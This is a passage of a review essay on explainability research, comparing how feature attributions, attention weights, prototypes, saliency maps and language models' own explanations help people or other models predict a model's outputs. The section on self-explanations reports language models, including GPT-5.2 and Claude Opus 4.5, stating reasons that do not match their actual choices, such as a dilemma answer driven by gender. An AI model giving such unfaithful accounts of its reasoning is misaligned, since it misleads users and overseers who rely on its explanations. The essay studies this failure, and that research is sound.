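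In Hong and Roth's study with people, a language model made the same yes/no prediction as the human participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and 60% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.2. Chen and colleagues' result may differ because their annotators had passed an exam and judged whether an explanation implied an answer, while Hong and Roth's participants guessed what the model would say. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the language models' accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on which one made the predictions, but raised people's accuracy by only two points on a smaller set of questions.

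Language models used as predictors have biases that can affect the gain. Hong and Roth describe a tendency to repeat the original answer when predicting the answer to a changed question. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite error. When the answer had stayed the same, their five predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Some of the measured benefit therefore came from correcting a bias that people may not share. The three weaker predictors also gained more, improving by 11 or 12 points, while the two stronger ones, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, improved by about 5.

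A more basic problem is that a language model may ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. On several datasets, the language models still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so always guessing the true label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language models must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Balancing by correctness is therefore a weaker safeguard with language models that tend to make the same mistakes as the model they are predicting. Telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

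One remedy is to hide the class names, so that a classifier of professions outputs "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". The language model then has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this allows another kind of leak, because explanations can score well just by revealing the hidden names. In their tests, an empty explanation that only matched each hidden label to its real name scored higher than every genuine explanation of the same type. They recommend including such an explanation in every test as a warning, using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several language models as predictors.

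Researchers can also train a small "student" model to imitate the model they want to explain, and check whether the student learns better when its training includes explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared this method with asking a language model to predict the model's behavior. The two methods broadly agreed about step-by-step reasoning but not about feature attributions put into words, for which the rankings were sometimes reversed. Hong and Roth consider it an open question how closely either method's scores reflect what people would learn.

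### Predicting a model and repairing it

Doshi-Velez and Kim present the simulation tests as simplified substitutes for real tasks. They recommend that researchers with a particular use in mind test that use directly, for example by checking whether people find more errors. They leave open how to design a simple task that keeps the essentials of the real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether explanations with higher precision make debugging easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness for a person's goal from its faithfulness and from how convincing it seems, and argues that no single measure is enough.

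People can sometimes repair a model without learning to predict it, like the crowdworkers who judged phrases for FIND or named hockey words for Smith-Renner and colleagues. Predicting a model well doesn't guarantee a good repair either. Alice might predict the folder correctly for 95% of her messages, but the other 5% could include all of Bob's notes about hockey. Even if she predicted every message correctly, she would have learned only how the current model behaves. To repair it, she also needs to know what a correction would do, which the students who sorted the Enron mail had trouble with. In a test closer to explanatory debugging, researchers would ask Alice which messages will move if she lowers the weight of Bob's name, then make the change and count how many she got right.

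Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual question is closer to the task of repairing a model than the version that replaced it. A person asked what would get Bob's note into "sports" starts with the result she wants and looks for a change that would produce it. But she answers with a change to the message, while Alice has to change the model. If Alice learns that the note would have gone to "sports" had Carol sent it, she knows that the sender matters, but not how to reduce the sender's influence on the model.

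## Do feature attributions, attention or examples help people predict a model?

In most experiments, people who saw feature attributions, attention weights or similar examples predicted a model's outputs about as well as people who saw none. A few explanations helped. Hase and Bansal found both results in a single study whose design avoided the faults of earlier tests.

### Two clear effects among twenty

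The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers analysed 2,166 predictions from 39 tests and compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights, and Anchors gave a rule. The "decision boundary" method changed the input step by step until the network's prediction flipped. The prototype method showed the most similar typical case and the features that made it similar. A composite explanation combined all four.

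The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after people saw explanations. The first two result columns group the predictions by the data, and the last two group the same predictions by the type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
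| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the income table (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The estimates are also imprecise. LIME's true effect on the income table could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and the prototypes' effect in the counterfactual test anywhere from 1 to 18.

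Practice probably doesn't explain LIME's result. Everyone answered the same questions twice, but people who saw the other explanations of the income model had just as much practice and gained only 0 to 5 points. The composite explanation included LIME's but raised accuracy on the income table by only 0.3 points, which is harder to explain. People may have overlooked the useful part among the other information, or LIME's gain may have been partly luck.

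The prototype result is harder to interpret because the people who saw prototypes were predicting a slightly different network from the one the other participants predicted. LIME and Anchors can explain any model, but the prototype method is itself a model, which gives each input the class of the prototype it most resembles. Its explanations therefore had the advantage of showing a step the model really took.

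The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income table, the composite explanation averaged 5.1, the second-highest rating, but barely helped students predict the model. Prototypes got the lowest rating there, 4.2. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to answer the matching counterfactual question correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but a designer couldn't use such ratings to choose an explanation.

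### A funny moment and a bittersweet film

Two of the counterfactual questions show what the explanations could and could not convey. In the first, the model had judged the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive, and the question was whether its prediction would change if the sentence became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

The model's prediction stayed positive. Three of six answers were right before people saw an explanation, and five of six were right after they saw a LIME or prototype explanation. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which came to 1.04 together with the baseline (the score before any words count), and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The new sentence kept the positive words, and "bothers" is about as negative as "sucks", so a reader could work out that the prediction would not change. The prototype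 was a review that called a film "perfectly acceptable" though not great. The new sentence has the same pattern of a complaint, a "but" and some mild praise.

In the second question, the program had changed the "bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into a "teary film", "vibrant with devoid events". This time the prediction changed from positive to negative. After seeing the explanations, people got only seven of 13 answers right, and no method improved on their earlier answers.

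The Anchors rule was that the model predicts "positive" if the sentence contains "bittersweet". The new sentence didn't contain that word, so the rule did not apply. LIME started from a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words with weights smaller than 0.04. Three of those words had changed in the new sentence, but losing all three would move the score by less than 0.12, so a reader would expect the prediction to stay positive. LIME had measured only the effect of removing words from the original sentence, not the effect of adding "devoid".

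The decision boundary method showed a version of the review that the model classified as negative, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. A reader could not tell whether "teary" and "devoid" would have the same effect. The prototype was an admiring review of another film, with no words marked as important.

### What attention weights can tell a reader

Unlike LIME's scores, attention weights are part of the model's own computation, which is why many researchers took them for explanations. The networks in the original dispute read a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers, h(t), for each word position *t*. The attention weights, α(t), add up to 1. The network uses them to average the lists, and it bases its prediction on that average:

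average = sum over t of α(t) × h(t)

Because the network reads in both directions, h(t) depends on the neighbouring words as well as the word at position t. In an extreme case, every position could end up with the same list, and any set of weights would then give the same average and the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace examined a trained network's attention weights on a long, negative film review. The network put most weight on "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

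Their other experiment matters more for predicting the model. They removed words one at a time and compared the effect of each removal with the word's attention weight, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, tau was about 0.3, so a reader who saw "waste" shaded darkly would have only weak reason to expect a different prediction without it. Attention agreed better with the gradient, another measure of importance, in a simpler network that handled each word separately (0.65) than in the network that read in both directions (0.37).

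The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), accepted the finding about weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, although the network had learned the two together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, but these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They also found that some tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, making all the attention weights equal lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights there could not have explained much.

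In their most constructive test, they passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with weights from the trained network and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The trained weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

This doesn't settle whether attention helps users, because nobody in either study predicted a model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the information in the weights as a measure of word importance that is "not model-dependent". That information shows which words matter for judging a film review, which most readers already know. To predict a particular model, people need to know where it departs from common sense. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later researchers argued that the value of attention as an explanation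 depends heavily on the task.

### Feedback worked better than maps

Before the dispute began, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had tested how well people could predict a model that answers questions about pictures (*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, 2018). Each of 280 crowdworkers saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer.

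The explanations were a map of the model's attention to the picture and the question, a Grad-CAM map, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming them. None made a significant difference, whether people saw them during practice, during the test or both. Most groups could see the explanation for the case they were predicting, which should have made the task easier.

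Telling people what the model had done worked much better. After 50 practice pictures with immediate feedback, they correctly predicted whether the model would succeed about 76% of the time, compared with 63% without feedback. Their accuracy at predicting its exact answer rose from 21% to 51%.

The model had habits that people can easily learn by seeing many of its answers. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. Asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole scene. An attention map, however, shows only where the model attended in one picture. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they also found that they easily "hallucinated" patterns in the maps.

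People could not have learned much from the confidence bars, however carefully they studied them, because the bars contained too little information. A small network trained on the model's confidence in all 1,000 possible answers could predict its failures with 81% accuracy. A similar network given only the top five values, as shown in the bars, reached 61%, barely better than always predicting success (58%).

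### A good teacher for machines

Attention did much better when the learners were other models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained student models to imitate a film-review classifier. Some students also learned which 10% of the words in each review an attribution method had picked out. At test time, all the students saw only the reviews. The study measured an explanation's benefit by how much it improved the student's accuracy.

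One student correctly predicted 92.6% of the teacher's outputs after 2,000 examples without explanations. Attention raised its accuracy to 95.2%, removing about a third of its errors. Integrated gradients raised accuracy to 93.6%, and LIME made no difference.

This student learned by adjusting its own attention to match the highlighted words, which might have favoured attention as an explanation. But the teacher's attention also helped a student that had no attention mechanism and learned to predict the highlighted words as a second task. After 4,000 examples, that student's accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 78.1% with highlights from the teacher's attention and 75.8% with random highlights, so more than half of the apparent benefit may have had nothing to do with the teacher.

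Pruthi and colleagues then gave 30 crowdworkers similar training. Each read 40 reviews with the classifier's predictions and highlighted words, then predicted its output for 20 reviews without highlights. The classifier had misclassified half of those 20. People trained with attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random highlights. With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the explanations that worked best for training machines also helped people.

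The student models saw at least a thousand examples and adjusted millions of weights to fit the highlights, while people saw 40 examples and had to remember what they noticed. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the automated test was not designed to copy the experiment with people, and recommends giving simulated users the same information a person would receive.

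The methods also tended to highlight different words. On average, only 15% of LIME's top words were also among the top words by attention, compared with 10% for randomly chosen words. Alice's mail program might highlight "Bob" if it used LIME and "Saturday" in the same message if it used attention, and she would have no way to know which to believe.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) also reached a negative conclusion about attention, after comparing it with other explanations in human studies of how well people understood a model.

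### Noticing the ears of a cat

Attributions should work better for pictures than for text, since people can take in a highlighted region at a glance. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 pictures. For each picture, they could see how the network had classified 12 similar ones. Half also saw saliency maps of those 12 pictures, which marked the pixels that had counted for or against the network's answer.

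People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture in 14. Both groups predicted poorly. The network had reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, sometimes wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, though the participants didn't know this. The maps did not make people more confident.

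The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84% of these were things a map can point to, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing the ears did not help more. A map shows that the ears mattered in one picture, but not how much the score would fall without them, or whether ears would still matter if the cat were facing away. It cannot mark properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and brightness, and may distract people from them. When the network misses an animal, the map is nearly empty because there was little evidence to highlight. People were worst at predicting these cases, getting 37% right across all groups.

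Looking harder would not always help either, since attributions can highlight things that a network ignores, like the watermark in Clark and colleagues' pictures.

### Changing the output without predicting it

Someone who can't predict a model may still learn how to influence it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested people's ability to do each with models that judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. People are only around 60% accurate at this task themselves, so they could not predict the models just by knowing the right answer.

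Each of the 173 crowdworkers first guessed the model's prediction for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its prediction, which updated as they typed. The edited review had to describe the same experience, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent a rude receptionist. Some people saw highlighted words in the 20 practice reviews, but no one saw them in the ten test reviews.

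No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about the model's verdicts, even when the model was linear. People who had seen the linear model's weights guessed 54.5% of its verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who had not seen them. This negative result is stronger than the earlier ones because each person had tried about 225 versions of reviews on the model and could test any theory they had.

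The editing results were different. The second model was a version of BERT, which the researchers explained in four ways. Two were LIME and integrated gradients. For the other two, they trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's verdicts on 13,700 more reviews, then highlighted words according to the linear model's weights. One group saw only these highlights, and another also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

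| Explanation of BERT during practice | Correct guesses | Average drop in confidence on test reviews | Verdicts changed on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

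Only the last group did significantly better at editing than the group without explanations. It changed more than twice as many verdicts, although it was no better at guessing them. For the linear model, people who had seen the weights lowered its confidence by 3 points more than people who had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but their estimate ranges from just below zero to 6 points.

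People did pay attention to the other explanations. More than 40% of all edits were to the 20% of words that were most strongly highlighted. But LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, and the next review contains mostly different words. The word list stayed the same throughout, and people could remember some of it. In the test, about one in five edits involved a word from the list.

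Editing a review to lower the model's confidence also requires less knowledge than guessing the model's verdict. A person who guesses has to weigh all the words in the review against each other, while a person who edits only needs to know one word that counts against the verdict and find a place for it. Alice might learn from such a list that "schedule" pushes messages towards "project", and use this to correct the model, without being able to predict how it will classify a message containing "schedule", "hockey" and "Bob".

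### Similar cases

People who are shown examples don't have to interpret scores, but they do have to work out what the examples have in common. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues (2019) with a program that recognises sketches. Seeing typical drawings of the intended object helped people understand the program better and raised their opinion of its abilities. Seeing comparisons with other drawings did not always raise their opinion, possibly because the comparisons exposed the program's limits.

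For text, *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) reports the most favourable figures. It adds a layer of prototypes to a language model such as BERT, so that the model classifies a text by its similarity to typical training texts. Crowdworkers tried to reproduce the model's decisions about the sentiment of film reviews and about whether a sentence answers a question.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Questions and sentences |
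|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Nearest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

These percentages are far higher than those in the other experiments, mainly because the test was easier. The workers saw the explanation of the same text whose classification they had to reproduce. If the five nearest prototypes are all glowing reviews, the model has almost certainly answered "positive", because it classifies a text by its nearest prototypes. The film-review model was also right about 97% of the time, so anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one would match nearly all its decisions. Random prototypes are a poor baseline because they can mislead, which may be why people who saw them did worse than chance. The results show that people can infer a decision from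 its prototypes, but not that they could predict the model's decision on the next text.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared examples with more alternatives than any other study. They gave 286 crowdworkers 14 short stories about imaginary people, each with a multiple-choice question and an answer suggested by a virtual agent. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation: three similar cases, a decision tree, importance scores, a counterfactual, a sentence naming the most relevant feature, the probability of each answer, or the share of experts who had chosen it. An eighth group saw no explanation.

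The groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took or how often they followed the agent's advice. They did differ in how explainable they found the agent. On a scale from 30 to 210, they rated it 177 with counterfactuals, 172 with similar cases, 158 with no explanation and 145 with probabilities. People who gave higher ratings also answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in correct answers.

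This experiment tested how people made decisions with advice. There was no model to predict, because the researchers had written the suggestions and explanations themselves. The explanations always supported the suggested answer, including the five times it was wrong. The experiment is useful mainly as another reason not to choose explanations by their ratings.

### What the successful explanations had in common

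The studies differ so much in design that their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Task | Participants | Design | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Predict a model's answers about pictures, or whether they are right | 280 crowdworkers | Separate groups; explanations usually beside the test picture | None clear; feedback added 13 to 30 points |
| Hase and Bansal | Predict models of film reviews and income | 32 students | Same people before and after explanations | LIME +11 points on income; prototypes +10 in the counterfactual test |
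| Pruthi and colleagues | Predict a model of film reviews | 30 crowdworkers | Separate groups; highlights in practice only | None clear; random highlights scored highest |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict whether a network will recognise an animal | 64 people with technical training | Separate groups; maps on similar pictures only | +6 points |
| Arora and colleagues | Guess a model's verdict on hotel reviews, then edit them | 173 crowdworkers | Separate groups; explanations in practice only | None clear on guesses; a word list lowered confidence by 14 more points |
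| Xie and colleagues | Reproduce a model's decisions about text | Three crowdworkers per text | Explanations of the tested texts themselves | Prototypes 2 to 3 points ahead of LIME |
| Silva and colleagues | Answer questions with an agent's advice | 286 crowdworkers | Separate groups; explanations beside each question | None clear on accuracy |

LIME's one success was with tabular data, where every case has the same few columns. A person who learns that age or education counted heavily for one applicant can look at the same column for the next. Text repeats much less. Jain and Wallace counted about 16,000 different words in a collection of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Someone who studies 16 such sentences sees about 300 words, most of which will not appear in the test.

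Even with tabular data, people may be unable to predict a model that uses many features. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people tried to predict the outputs of linear models of property prices. They could predict a model with two features, because they could do the sum themselves, but not one with eight.

A linear or other additive model helps because each feature counts in the same way in every case. But the model of hotel reviews was linear too, and showing people its weights didn't enable them to predict it. The list of features also needs to be short. EluciDebug had an additive model and a starting vocabulary of ten words, and its users did well on a prediction test that showed them a chart of the weights. Kruschel and colleagues' 2026 graphs of bicycle rentals follow the same approach.

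People also seem to do better when they don't have to remember the explanation. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on the screen, the five methods raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points. In the forward test, where it didn't stay on the screen, the average gain was 0.2 points. The researchers suggest that this is why prototypes helped in one test and not in the other. The comparison isn't exact, because people started with lower accuracy in the counterfactual test and had more room to improve. The experiment with questions about pictures also showed that having the explanation in view isn't enough by itself.

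The word list and the feedback helped for another reason: they showed how the model behaves in general. Attributions, attention weights and similar cases normally explain one decision and leave the person to generalise from it. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a measure of how strongly the model responds to a feature across many pictures, such as how much a nose counts towards "cat".

The models in these experiments are now outdated. Most of the experiments used small networks trained for a single task, and the largest language models were versions of BERT and its close relatives. Their findings about people's limited memory and attention probably still hold, since people haven't changed, but larger models may depend even more on combinations of words. Sun discusses this problem in fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with evidence. Highlighting "Rodney" and "California"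 doesn't show that the model matched the Rodney in the claim with the Rodney in the evidence. Newer methods therefore highlight pairs of interacting words or phrases. According to Sun, research has also been moving from highlights towards free-text explanations, which can describe such a connection in a sentence.

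## Do language models' own explanations help people predict them?

If a language model sorts Alice's mail, she can ask it why it filed Bob's note under "project", and it will answer in sentences. Such a self-explanation can state a rule or an exception, which a shaded word cannot. In tests where other language models make the predictions, self-explanations have usually made a model easier to predict. When people took one of these tests, the explanations made them much more confident but hardly more accurate.

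### Predicting a diagnosis from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked a yes-or-no question about each person, such as whether a patient with chest pain had heart disease. The models answered and explained their answers. Six sets of questions concerned health, jobs, income and banking, and a seventh contained moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. Five language models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer similar cases, with and without seeing its explanations.

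Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict. The normalised gain (the share of prediction errors removed) ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for one of the smaller Gemma 3 models. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which left about two thirds of their original errors.

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, but size made no clear difference among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longer reasoning barely improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations and did not improve GPT-5.2's.

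An explanation can help a lot in these tasks, because it is hard to guess how a model weighs chest pain against cholesterol. Similarly, in the tests by Poché and colleagues, explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. With film reviews, the language models that did the predicting gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they had read. A patient's record also contains only about ten facts, so a short explanation can cover the important ones.

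Even so, the gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions less accurate. The predictors made about 30% more mistakes on the dilemmas with one Gemma 3 model's explanations than without them.

### Four men and four women

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to let the car continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures".

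Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the car to continue straight again if the men and women swapped places. But in that version GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men died both times, so the model's choices followed the victims' gender rather than the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations did so, depending on the model. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary, but repeated runs suggest that only a minority are. The researchers saw no explanations that mentioned this uncertainty.

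Most misleading explanations are not cases of hidden bias, although the dilemma looks like one. When the models predicted incomes, their explanations misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the facts that matter most to the task.

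An average gain makes self-explanations worth reading, but Alice can't tell from it whether the one she is reading is misleading.

### Whole sentences, single words and reasoning

Hong and Roth, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, then tried to predict the small models' exact answers to different questions about the same passages. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

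For the attributions, a program altered parts of each passage, measured how much the answer changed, and ranked the parts by influence. A fixed template then stated that the model had relied mainly on the top-ranked sentence or word. In another version, a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as a more fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

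| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Fluent rewriting of the evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Self-explanation after the answer (post hoc) | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

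Single words were almost useless, presumably because a word such as "1263" means little without its sentence. Quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The fluent versions read better than the templates but helped far less than a quoted sentence. The rewriting model had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped useful detail, as a designer could easily do when polishing explanations for readability.

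Step-by-step reasoning was by far the most helpful here, but not in two other studies. In Hong and Roth's other study, where language models predicted answers to yes-or-no questions, reasoning and post hoc explanations helped about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped more than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

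The difference may be partly because both questions in the reading test were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could help to answer the other. In one pair, GPT-5 mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, it predicted 1890. Any careful reader could have noticed that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning included this fact, and after seeing it, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

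### Information about the task and about the model

To see how much of the benefit was of this kind, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

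Mayne and colleagues made the opposite swap, keeping the model to be predicted but replacing its explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across all five families, the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain.

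Mayne and colleagues put more weight on the remaining advantage than Hong and Roth do. In every family, models' own explanations outperformed the replacements by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when those came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning that only the model itself could see, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage, though the smallest of the five families.

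A less striking explanation is that a model probably weighs age and cholesterol in much the same way when it explains a diagnosis as when it makes one. Its explanation would then fit its own answers better than an outsider's would, even if the model had no access to its own internal processing. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they had seen only one of the model's answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, removed that disadvantage. They trained two models on the same 24,000 or so examples of how one of them reacts to changes in its prompt, then had both predict that model's reactions to new changes. They ran the test with each model as the target. A model with privileged access to itself should have predicted its own reactions better than the other model could, but neither did. An earlier study of the same two models had found such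 an advantage in a narrower test, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

If explanations help mostly by giving people information about the task, a second model could explain how Alice's mail was sorted almost as well as the model that sorted it. But neither explanation would tell her much about where her own model departs from common sense.

### More confident, hardly more accurate

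In the human study for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the robot's answer and a changed version of the question. They guessed the robot's answer to the changed version, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote their reasons. Then they did the same with the robot's explanation of its original answer in view.

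Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance.

In Hong and Roth's study, self-explanations improved people's simulation accuracy on some sets of questions but not others. Accuracy rose by six points when the changed question contained extra background facts, and by four when it replaced a key term or overturned an assumption. On the three sets of questions that language models had written freely, it fell by two points for one, stayed the same for another and rose by one point for the third. Hong and Roth call the improvements "modest and uneven" in their discussion, which describes these results better than the claim in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both language models and people.

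The participants' reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. For example, the robot had explained that school lunch programmes serve "eligible" students, so one participant inferred that it would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students.

In other cases the explanation only confirmed what people already thought. If the new question nearly paraphrased the old one, they expected the model to give the same answer and were usually right. The explanation could then raise their confidence without changing their prediction.

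Explanations were also of little use when the new question changed a condition they didn't cover. According to one of the robot's explanations, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed the conditions, and a participant could not tell whether the robot's answer would change.

Finally, a plausible detail that did not determine the robot's answer could lead people away from a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous.

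Hong and Roth picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each pattern was. Some people may also have felt surer simply because they had thought about the question twice. The study can't rule this out because, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, no group took a second look without explanations or with placebic ones. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. It also covered only yes-or-no questions and one model that is now old.

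Its most important result may be that language models, tested in the automated version, gained far more from explanations than people did. Mayne and colleagues also measured gains only in language models. People might gain much less from the same explanations, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Which step mattered?

Step-by-step reasoning looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, and users who edit it have to choose which step to change. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps matter. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen 3's reasoning on simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, had the model continue from a later point, and checked whether the meaning of its next sentence changed.

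Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a stretch of reasoning with one target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick, from the four, the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target would begin.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, was an obvious candidate. When the "Hmm" sentence was removed, the model started its next sentence differently, with "So first, maybe I should find".

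Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Technical education, experience with AI, and taking more time made no significant difference. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen 3 (21%, below chance).

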